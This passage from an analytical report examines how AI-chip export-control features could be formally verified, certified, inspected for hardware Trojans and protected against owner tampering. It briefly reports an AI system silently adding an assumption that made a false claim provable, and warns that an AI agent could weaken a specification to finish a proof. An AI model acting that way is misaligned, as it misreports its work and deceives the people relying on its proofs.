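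Out(*c*, *r*, *t*) = Out(*c*, *r′*, *t*)

The comparison is tick by tick, so a job that finished one tick late would break the equation. The reporting inputs include malformed challenges, a flood of challenges, messages signed with a stolen landmark key, and silence. If the designers also count the reporting unit's firmware as an input, the proof covers a hostile update to that firmware. The proof needs no assumptions about cryptography, so it would still hold if the break that specialists now suspect in P-256 turned out to be real.

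The proof would not show that the reports are true, because a reporting unit that always reported its location as Singapore would satisfy the equation. The proof also would not cover the agent on the server or an update to the compute unit's firmware, which is part of *c*. The vendor could still add an off-switch through a firmware update, so joint firmware signing remains necessary.

The main assumption is that the model includes every connection between the two units. They may share a power supply, a reset line or a route to memory. If the model left out power, and the reporting unit could draw enough of it to slow the chip, the promise would be false even though the theorem was true.

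Today's GPUs would probably fail the strict version because their security processors share resources with the rest of the chip. It would be easier to meet if the reporting unit read the chip's firmware measurements on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone had asked for them, so that a request caused no extra reads. It would also be easier to meet if the specification allowed a small total delay, such as a millisecond a day, which no owner would notice.

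The nearest existing result is an MIT thesis, *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau, 2026). It defines isolation by comparison with "air-gapped machines", so programs that share a processor must behave as if each ran on its own machine, timing included. Lau's case study is a multicore research processor using RISC-V, an open instruction set. The method rules out whole classes of timing interference, including ones that nobody has discovered yet. A report-only feature needs this kind of guarantee, but Lau's processor is much smaller than a GPU.

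### A specification for a licence feature

A licence feature needs at least four requirements, because the regulator and the owner want different things from it.

| Requirement | Who wants it | What a proof would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The chip never does more work than its valid licences allow | Regulator | Nobody can forge a signature |
| The chip counts each licence only once | Regulator | The record of used licences survives power cuts |
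| The chip never refuses work while it has allowance left | Owner | The meter and sensors have no physical fault |
| A stopped chip returns to full speed within a minute of receiving a valid licence | Owner | The chip has power and its memory works |

A chip that never starts would meet both of the regulator's requirements. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a licence feature as "formally verified" without having proved anything about false trips.

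Checking the owner's requirements can also expose flaws. Petrie's offline licensing design would fail the recovery requirement if it stored serial numbers in 100 eFuses. A verification tool would report the 101st licence as a counterexample, because the chip would have no way to record it. The design also discards unused allowance when it loses power. That breaks the third requirement if "allowance left" includes allowance from before the power cut, so the vendor and its customers should agree on the definition before anyone makes the chip.

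All four requirements apply only to the chip, not to the renewal service. If the service went down and no licences arrived, every chip could stop while still meeting the specification.

### What people have proved so far

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe the seL4 proof as showing that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The work took about 20 person-years. The original 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, start-up code and hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to cover the compiled program and keeping each program's information separate, but not timing.

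Work on hardware security modules is more relevant to a chip's root of trust, because the two do nearly the same job. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) introduced a system called Knox and used it to verify three simple modules. The proofs cover software and circuit together, including timing.

The test for leaks starts with a short specification of what the module should do. Someone then builds an emulator that can query the specification but has no other access to the module's secrets. If the emulator can reproduce every signal on the real module's wires, at every clock tick, for any input an attacker might send, then those wires can't leak anything the specification doesn't allow.

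Knox couldn't handle the public-key signatures that every location reply needs, but its successor, Parfait, can. In 2024, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues proved in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* that a signing module with 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of circuit description leaks nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows. Verifying their modules on a second processor took only two more hours of a developer's time. The proof doesn't cover physical attacks, such as measuring the module's power use, and the method works only for simple processors. Fast processors that reorder their instructions would need new techniques.

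One of Parfait's processors is Ibex, the core of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust. This doesn't verify OpenTitan as a whole, which contains a great deal of other circuitry. Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022, is closer to what a mandate would use. Its public code includes formal properties for several cryptographic circuits, but these cover separate blocks, not the whole root of trust. An end-to-end proof for Caliptra, like Parfait's, looks like the most useful next project for anyone who wants a report-only mandate to be credible.

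### What AI has changed

Until recently, the standard objection to all of this was cost. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started with existing test programs, each of which feeds inputs to one part of a library, and set out to prove that they don't crash on any input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs for any input under 64 megabytes, and the work took a few weeks. The proofs assume a single-threaded program running on RISC-V with a fixed amount of memory.

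These proofs show that the programs don't crash, not that they produce the right answers. That is still valuable for a location agent, because a crash is one of the main ways a harmless reporting tool could disrupt a server. Most data-centre servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering the behaviour of a complete x86 Linux program, so x86 verification is catching up.

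In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, on a detailed model of RISC-V hardware that includes interrupts and power failures. AI agents wrote most of the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for every line of the kernel. The verification took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

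Their theorem leaves out two things that matter for a mandated feature. It limits what the system may do but doesn't guarantee that the system will do anything, so it has no equivalent of the owner's requirement that a stopped chip recover. It also doesn't show that programs are isolated, meaning that one can't learn about another. Both gaps come from what Kaashoek and Zeldovich chose to prove first, and Lau's thesis suggests that at least isolation could be proven.

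Nobody needs to read 1.6 million lines of proof, because a small program called a proof checker can check them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI model writing a proof invents nonsense, since the checker will reject any step that doesn't follow. A regulator and a suspicious foreign buyer could each run the checker.

Work on circuits is less advanced than work on software, but it is moving in the same direction. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) describes AI agents that write properties for a circuit, try to prove them, and use each counterexample to repair the design. The system uses only free tools. This matters for a mandate because commercial verification tools are expensive and have restrictive licences, and a proof won't reassure people outside the vendor if they can't afford to check it.

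### What if the specification is wrong?

A proof shows that a design meets its specification. Critics of formal verification have a good argument that even a flawless proof can be useless if the specification is wrong.

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, give alarming examples. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of a widely used database's coordination code, it returned essentially a textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to the database's code. Across the leading AI models, such specifications scored almost 100% on grammar and about 46% on matching the real code. Another AI system, asked to formalise the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51, quietly added the requirement that *x* be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption,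 so the false claim became provable.

Errors can also occur in code that the proof doesn't cover or in models that it relies on. *who watches the watchers* describes a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the proved code, but did find two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model that their proof relied on.

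The objection is correct, but it applies at least as strongly to testing, because testers also need to know what the right behaviour is. In practice, a proof helps by reducing how much people have to get right. In the Parfait example, a reviewer has to judge 40 lines instead of 15,800, which is few enough for a regulator, an owner and a hostile cryptographer to read and argue about.

They can also test the specification itself, by asking which past disasters it would have ruled out. For the four licence requirements, the results are mixed:

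- A Newag-style lock that stops a chip at certain coordinates breaks the rule against refusing work, provided the model treats location as something that can vary.
- A Mozilla-style certificate expiry breaks it too, but only if the model lets the date run past every certificate's expiry.
- An O2-style failure of the renewal service breaks nothing, so the specification needs a companion that covers the service.
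- A false trip caused by a power glitch breaks nothing either, if the model leaves out voltage.

Engineers should also plant faults in the design and confirm that the proof then fails. If it still succeeds, the specification is too weak. Whoever writes the specification shouldn't also have to prove that the design meets it, because a person or AI agent under pressure to finish a proof can weaken the specification to make the proof easier.

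The term "formally verified" is too vague to put in a regulation. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use the term to mean many different things. A rule should instead require the vendor to publish the exact theorem, the model and the assumptions.

### What certificates add

Regulators usually rely on certificates, because few have staff who can read a proof. Three certification schemes are likely candidates, and each would need adjusting.

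IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. At the highest of its four safety integrity levels, SIL 4, a system that works continuously may have between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours. That seems close to the cluster target, but it leaves out needless shutdowns, the failures that matter to a chip's owner. The standard treats these as *safe* failures because stopping a chemical plant is normally the safe thing to do. Applied to an off-switch without changes, a SIL certificate would limit how often the switch failed to stop a chip, but not how often it tripped falsely. An owner would need the certifier to treat "keep a lawful chip running" as a safety function with its own target.

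According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but also acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. To address design mistakes, it relies mostly on prescribing careful working methods.

Under the Common Criteria scheme, governments recognise one another's security evaluations. The vendor writes a document listing the threats its product resists, and an approved laboratory checks the evidence at one of seven levels, the highest of which requires formal methods. A higher level means closer scrutiny of the vendor's claims, however modest they are, so an off-switch could reach a high level even if its document left out false stops altogether. The regulator should write the list of claims with owners' representatives and require every vendor to use it.

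FIPS 140-3, the American and Canadian standard for modules that hold keys, requires a module to stop all cryptographic work if it fails its self-test, which means failing closed. This is fine in a report-only design, since the chip misses some location checks but keeps computing. In a licence design, the failed module can't verify a renewal, so the chip will eventually stop.

Certified products can fail. In 2017, researchers found that security chips from the German company Infineon had been generating RSA keys with a flaw that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. The chips had passed both Common Criteria and the previous version of FIPS 140. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The evaluators had evidently missed a mathematical flaw in the product's most sensitive function.

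A certificate is still useful because it means an outsider checked whether the vendor ran its tests and which firmware version it tested. But each certificate covers only one release, and re-evaluation can take months. A mandate that allowed only certified firmware would leave chips exposed to known flaws while the fixes were re-evaluated. Vendors should be able to release urgent security fixes first and have them certified afterwards.

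### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe. It breaks one main claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each, and lists the assumptions that evidence depends on. Engineers already write assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants. For the claim that nobody can stop a chip through its report-only feature, part of the case might look like this.

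| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No message to the reporting unit can slow the compute unit | Proof of the isolation equation | The model includes shared power and reset lines |
| A broken reporting unit leaves the chip running | Fault injection on finished chips | The testers tried the right faults |
| The agent can't crash the server | No-crash proof, and a trial on a few machines | The agent runs with few privileges |
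| No firmware update can add an off-switch | Joint signing and a public log | The reviewers understand what they sign |
| The finished chip matches the verified design | Inspection of samples | The samples represent the rest |

The last row needs a different kind of evidence, because a proof covers the design file and not the manufactured chip. The table is mainly useful for focusing criticism. Anyone who doubts the case has to say which row they doubt, and the vendor then has to answer that doubt instead of pointing to a certificate.

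It is sometimes possible to combine a proof and a test into a single number. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a suitable architecture reduces the calculation to simple arithmetic. Suppose a chip stops only if its main licence processor orders a stop and a very simple monitor agrees. Let *p* be the chance that the main processor wrongly orders a stop at a given renewal, and *q* the chance that the monitor's design contains any mistake at all. A perfect monitor never agrees to a false stop. If one assumes the worst about an imperfect monitor, that it always agrees, the chance of a false stop is at most

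*p* × *q*

provided that doubts about the monitor are unrelated to the main processor's failure rate. This avoids having to assume that two programs fail on different inputs, which Butler and Finelli showed nobody can establish. If 300,000 clean renewals support a *p* of one in 100,000, and reviewers have 1% doubt about the monitor's proof, the result is one false stop in ten million renewals. At 60 days per renewal, that is about 0.07 per billion chip-hours, comfortably inside the cluster target.

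The 1% is a judgement that nobody can measure. It also applies to all the chips together, so there is a 1% chance that the whole fleet has a flawed monitor, which the low average rate does not show. The design makes the regulator's stop easier for a smuggler to prevent, because disabling either part is enough.

Showing that a feature fails safely is much easier if its designers plan for it from the start. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal methods are practical only for systems designed to suit them, with few interacting parts and simple relations between those parts. A reporting unit with its own small processor and a few wires to the rest of the chip fits that description, but a licence check spread through a GPU's firmware doesn't, and it would be very hard to make a convincing case after the fact that such a check fails safely.

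The case should also list in advance the results that would overturn it. A vendor might commit to suspending automatic stops if there were more than ten false trips in the first year, or if a single fault affected more than one site. Owners would then have a reason to report every false trip, and the regulator would get evidence from the field that no trial could have provided.

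## Can anyone show that the manufactured chip matches the design and resists tampering?

A mathematical proof covers a design file, but the owner receives a chip that several companies have handled since the file was checked, and any of them could have changed it. Once the chip is sold, whoever holds it can also attack it for as long as they like.

### Where a hidden change could get in

| Stage | What happens | How a hidden change could get in |
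|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers describe the circuit in code and buy some blocks ready-made | An employee or a block's supplier adds an extra function |
| Layout | Software turns the code into a map of transistors and wires | A compromised tool alters the map |
| Factory | A foundry such as TSMC makes masks from the map and prints the chips | Someone edits the files or the masks |
| Packaging and shipping | Other companies attach memory, mount the chip on a board and deliver it | Someone swaps the chip or adds a component |
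| Use | The vendor sends firmware updates | An update adds the function |

A proof about the circuit's code helps with the first row, and only for the blocks it includes. Engineers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) lists purchased blocks, malicious employees and hackers among the possible sources. At the factory, one person with access to the design files might be enough to insert one. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rest of the production line would then manufacture the altered design.

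American regulators would worry mainly about factories and smugglers, while a buyer in China or the Gulf would worry about the American designer. Most research on detection addresses only the regulators' concern, because it assumes that the design is trustworthy. If the designer is also a suspect, inspectors have to check that the chip matches the design and, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes, that the design itself contains no backdoor.

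A hidden change could stop the chip on a signal, leak its secrets or make it wear out early. It could also weaken the random numbers the chip uses to generate its identity key, which would undermine even a report-only feature.

Becker and colleagues showed how someone might tamper with a chip during manufacture almost invisibly. A transistor's behaviour depends on dopants, small amounts of other elements that the factory adds to the silicon. Using the wrong dopant in a few places can hold a circuit's output constant without changing any of the wiring. They applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which should produce numbers with 128 unpredictable bits. The altered version had only as many unpredictable bits as the attacker chose, yet it passed its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests for randomness.

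If the attacker chose 32 bits, a computer checking a million numbers a second could try all of the about 4.3 billion possibilities in 72 minutes. The attacker could then work out the chip's identity key and answer its location checks from anywhere. This was a demonstration, and when Becker and colleagues wrote, nobody had publicly reported a hardware Trojan in a real product.

### Comparing a chip with its design

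Inspectors can look for hidden changes by taking a chip apart and photographing it. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) found in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can reveal the dopant changes after all. But the inspector has to photograph a lower layer of the chip, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer.

The best public test of this kind of inspection is in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations. The researchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and compared every standard cell with the design file. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as one that reverses a signal, and a chip contains hundreds of thousands or more of them.

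The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one team secretly changed ten cells in each design file instead. The other team had to find the differences between the chips and the files. Generations of chip manufacturing processes are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer, finer ones.

| Generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
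| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

They found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. They caught all 16 added cells. In all three misses, one working cell had replaced another on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), a single speck can hide a whole row of cells on a 28 nm chip, so a clean room and a better microscope should help.

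A data-centre chip would be much harder to check. The area examined on the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre, while an Nvidia H100 covers 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph one layer of one H100. The H100 is also made with a much finer process, so the images would have to be sharper. A hundred microscopes would cut the time to about two weeks, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests dividing the work this way, at considerable expense.

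The number of false alarms also grows with chip size. At the 28 nm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000, which would take an analyst 17 weeks of full-time work to review at ten seconds each.

Inspecting only the root of trust would take far less work. A block with 100,000 cells would produce about 25 false alarms, few enough for an analyst to study each one closely. This could give good evidence that the circuit signing location reports is the one the designer published. It would not rule out a hidden off-switch, because someone could put one anywhere on the chip.

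### Cells that look the same but do different things

Better microscopes won't solve the whole problem. Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the 2023 images to find out whether the misses came from poor images or from the cells themselves. They averaged many images of each cell type to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots.

At 28 nm, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns of dots. In most of the close matches, one cell did the opposite of the other; for example, one passed a signal on unchanged and the other reversed it. Swapping two such cells changes what the chip does without moving any wires.

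Dorschel and colleagues showed what such a swap could do by altering the layout of Ibex, the OpenTitan processor that runs some of the verified Parfait modules. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. They tested the altered layouts in simulation and did not manufacture them. A flawless proof about the processor's code would still be true after the swaps, but it would no longer describe how the chip behaves.

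The remedy adds very little to a chip's size and power use if designers apply it early. Dorschel and colleagues set the layout software to avoid the nine types of cell in the lookalike pairs, which made the 28 nm design 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%. An attacker at the factory could still insert one of the banned cells, but an inspector could see that it differed from the cell in the design. Any mandate that relies on inspection should require this remedy.

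Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to become more common as processes shrink. This is a reasonable guess, since they had only one 28 nm library to study. Their method found all 40 of the original changes, improving on the earlier one. But they considered only attackers who swap standard cells, and they concede that no practical defence exists against a factory willing to change anything.

Even a chip that perfectly matches its layout may not behave as proven, because the proofs are about the circuit's code, and software translates that code into the layout. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking a scanned layout against the code as an open research problem. Inspectors could rerun the design software and compare the results, but this can take tens of thousands of processor cores, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

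The same list includes two more problems. An inspector has to confirm that the root of trust controls the chip and isn't a decoy. The first firmware a chip runs also measures itself, so a malicious version could report that it was clean. To rule that out, inspectors may have to use a microscope to read the memory that stores this firmware.

### What a sample says about the other chips

Inspection at this level of detail destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample, which gives statistical evidence about the rest. X-ray methods could in theory inspect a chip without destroying it, but according to Dorschel and colleagues they currently need a particle accelerator to reach a useful resolution.

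Suppose that a buyer receives 10,000 chips, picks some at random and has them taken apart. If a fraction *f* of the batch contains a hidden change, and inspection always recognises it, the chance that *n* samples all look clean is about

(1 − *f*)^*n*

| Altered chips in the batch | Chance that 30 samples miss them | Chance that 300 samples miss them |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4% | Practically 0% |
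| 100 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 97% |

At $30,000 a chip, 30 samples cost $900,000 and 300 cost $9 million, not including the microscopes. If none of the 300 is altered, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the batch is altered. In a batch of 10,000, that could still mean nearly 100 altered chips. If only one chip were altered, the buyer would have to destroy 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

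Sampling therefore works well for detecting a change to the masks, since the factory uses the same masks for every chip, but it is poor at detecting a few chips swapped in transit to a particular customer. Protecting against such swaps takes seals, guards and records of who handled the shipment.

The formula also assumes that inspectors can recognise an altered chip. If the alteration swaps one cell for a lookalike, it is as hard to spot on the 300th chip as on the first, so a larger sample doesn't help.

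Inspectors could compare the power use or timing of the surviving chips with measurements taken before the others were destroyed. Becker and colleagues reported in 2014 that such comparisons usually miss changes smaller than about one ten-thousandth of the chip. On an H100, they could miss a hidden circuit of several million transistors, which is far larger than the swaps in Ibex, which involved two cells.

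The buyer or regulator should choose the samples after delivery, from a list of serial numbers, since a vendor that knew which chips would be tested could supply clean ones. A clean batch is also only weak evidence that the next one is clean, because the factory may have used new masks.

### When the owner is the attacker

The 2025 attacks on trusted execution environments show how much a smuggler could do with a finished machine, without interfering with the factory. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep programs and data secret even from whoever runs the computer. It can also sign attestations to show a remote customer that the protection is on.

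In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that each used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that the first two worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also worked on the type in current servers.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the attack device described in *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and companies that relied on the technology had argued that this made the attacks unrealistic. A regulator should therefore be sceptical of a vendor's estimate of what an attack would cost until outsiders have tried one.

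The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine with full trusted status. With that key, they could sign false reports on an unprotected computer. They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. Customers would have believed their work was running on protected hardware when it wasn't.

Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from the GPU itself. Doing so in the same way would be harder because an AI accelerator's memory sits in the same package as the chip, which leaves no socket for the device. Their attack does show that a valid GPU attestation doesn't prove that the GPU belongs to the server presenting it. A timed location check is less vulnerable to this problem, since a borrowed GPU in another country would respond too slowly.

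Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude physical attacks from the threats their secure enclaves are meant to resist, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the research did not change that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD planned no fix. In response to WireTap, Intel recommended keeping servers in physically secure buildings and using cloud providers that offer such protection, according to The Hacker News (2025). Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objected that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand exactly this kind of physical access.

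The vendors' position is defensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the bank can reasonably trust the company's guards. But Schneier's objection is right for a mandated feature, because the person with physical access is the one the regulator wants to check. Security at a smuggler's warehouse does not stop the smuggler from tampering with the chips.

Many of the affected services responded by checking where their machines are, or by accepting only machines known to be in secure buildings. Intel says that owners can identify the machines they control by the certificates they hold. This helps customers who trust the owner, but a regulator couldn't use a chip's location as evidence that its key is safe, because the location check itself depends on the key being safe.

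Firmware updates can't repair much of this. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors. SecurityWeek reports that firmware updates also can't fix the flaw behind Battering RAM, an attack that needs a device costing about $50. Vendors can sometimes do more than they promise. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different physical attack, even though AMD considered that attack out of scope too.

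Some attacks need no extra hardware. Tom's Hardware describes one called Fabricked, in which a dishonest cloud company uses its control of a server's start-up firmware to read protected memory and forge AMD attestations.

A mandate should state which attacks the feature must resist, including attacks by an owner with months of physical access. Otherwise, a vendor could comply with a product that was never meant to resist attacks by its own customers.

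### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what owners could do with their chips. In February 2021 it released a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that ran at about half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards available for gamers. It said users couldn't remove the limit because the driver, the chip and the firmware checked one another.

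Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. By August 2021, mining software could reach about 70% of full speed on the newer limited cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored nearly full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

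The first bypass resulted from a mistake by the company that held the signing keys, not an attack. A mandated feature would face the same risk every time the vendor released firmware. The later bypasses are weaker evidence against a licence check, which only has to verify a signature. The limiter had to infer mining from a program's behaviour, which miners could disguise.

The limiter also slowed many cards for more than a year, which was most of the period when it mattered. A restriction that people eventually break can still be useful if it is only needed for a limited time. Export controls might benefit in the same way, since a chip loses much of its value within a few years.

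### The H20 and the demand to prove a negative

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks and submit supporting documents. It cited calls by American legislators for tracking functions in exported chips, and a claim that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote-shutdown functions.

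Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would allow remote access or control. The Taipei Times reported that it repeated the denial on 5 August in a blog post in English and Chinese. The same day, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, confirmed that the United States was discussing software or physical changes to chips to track their location better. A buyer had reason to care about both the chips Nvidia was selling, which its denial concerned, and the future ones Kratsios was describing.

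Press reports over the following weeks said that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20 and that Nvidia had told suppliers to pause work on it. In September, the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so better evidence from Nvidia might not have changed the outcome.

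No document could have proved to the regulator that Nvidia's chip had no backdoor. Testing could have found one, but no number of clean tests could have ruled one out. For example, a hidden function might activate only when it receives a secret 128-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

Inspecting the circuit avoids the need to guess the number, but inspectors can miss a lookalike cell, and the chips they take apart are not the ones in the data centre. A later firmware update could also add a function that was absent during the inspection.

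### What would make a denial believable

Nvidia could instead have made a narrower claim that outsiders could test, such as that the security processors in a particular shipment matched a published layout and ran firmware compiled from published source code. The regulator could have chosen chips from the shipment, taken them apart in its own laboratory to compare them with the layout, and compiled the source code itself to check that the result was identical to Nvidia's firmware.

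That would require Nvidia to reveal designs it keeps secret. It could reveal less by publishing only the designs of the security processor and its connections to the rest of the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading chips, so disclosure may do less harm than it seems. Publishing a design also helps attackers look for flaws, but the foreign buyers whose trust Nvidia wants can't check a secret one.

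Inspections by several states would be more convincing than an inspection by one. Suppose a buyer initially sees a 10% chance that the design contains a backdoor, and an inspection would find 90% of backdoors. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1.1%. A second clean result from a rival state, using different methods, lowers it to about 0.1%. But if both laboratories use the same imaging method and would overlook the same lookalike cells, the second result leaves the chance at about 1.1%.

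Rival states have different reasons to inspect the chips, which makes it harder for one government to hide a backdoor with its own laboratory's help. They might also make false accusations, so each laboratory should publish its images and keep some sampled chips intact for others to repeat the work.

A regulator could instead move the sensitive function out of the suspect chip and into a separate device from suppliers it trusts. It could also run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers to expose a backdoor in one of them. The owner would want to inspect the separate device as well, but it would be much smaller than a GPU. The chip and the device would have to stay together, so they would again need a sealed enclosure like the one in the flexHEG design.

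### How strong does the protection have to be?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that it will probably remain possible to circumvent verification features built into chips until research makes substantial progress. The missing pieces it lists include thoroughly tested open designs for secure start-up and tamper protection, the adoption of those designs in leading chips, and tamper-proof server enclosures. In early 2025, most of these problems were getting little or no attention. The funding it identifies for 2024 and 2025 totals at most about $14 million, roughly the price of 470 H100s.

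AI has since made mathematical proofs about software much easier to produce, so some of this work could go faster than it once seemed. But a new security circuit still has to go through design, manufacture and testing, and the chips already in data centres won't have it. O'Gara and colleagues argue that these long lead times are a reason to start the research before governments know which features they want.

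The opposing view is that a feature only has to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose that a smuggler buys chips for $30,000, can sell them in China for $45,000, and must spend $1,000 on each to defeat a licence check. If a fraction *b* of the attempts ruin the chip, the average profit per chip is

(1 − *b*) × $45,000 − $31,000

If one attempt in twenty fails, the smuggler still makes $11,750 a chip. The profit disappears once about 31% of attempts fail. Even a tamper response that is far from perfect could reach that rate, and it would only have to wipe the chip's keys, because a chip that can't prove its identity can't get another licence.

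This argument applies to smugglers who want money. A government that wants the computing power might accept losing half the chips, and it could pay for a laboratory to find a cheaper method. Once someone finds a flaw that software alone can exploit, defeating each additional chip costs almost nothing.

Imperfect protection is therefore good enough for a report-only feature aimed at commercial smuggling, as long as inspectors still visit and nobody treats a valid reply as proof. Wiping the key would leave the chip running but unable to reply, which would give investigators a lead. An off-switch needs stronger protection, because lawful owners bear the risk of false stops even if the best-equipped smugglers evade the switch. An agreement between rival states needs the strongest protection, because each side must assume the other will use its best laboratory to tamper with the chips.
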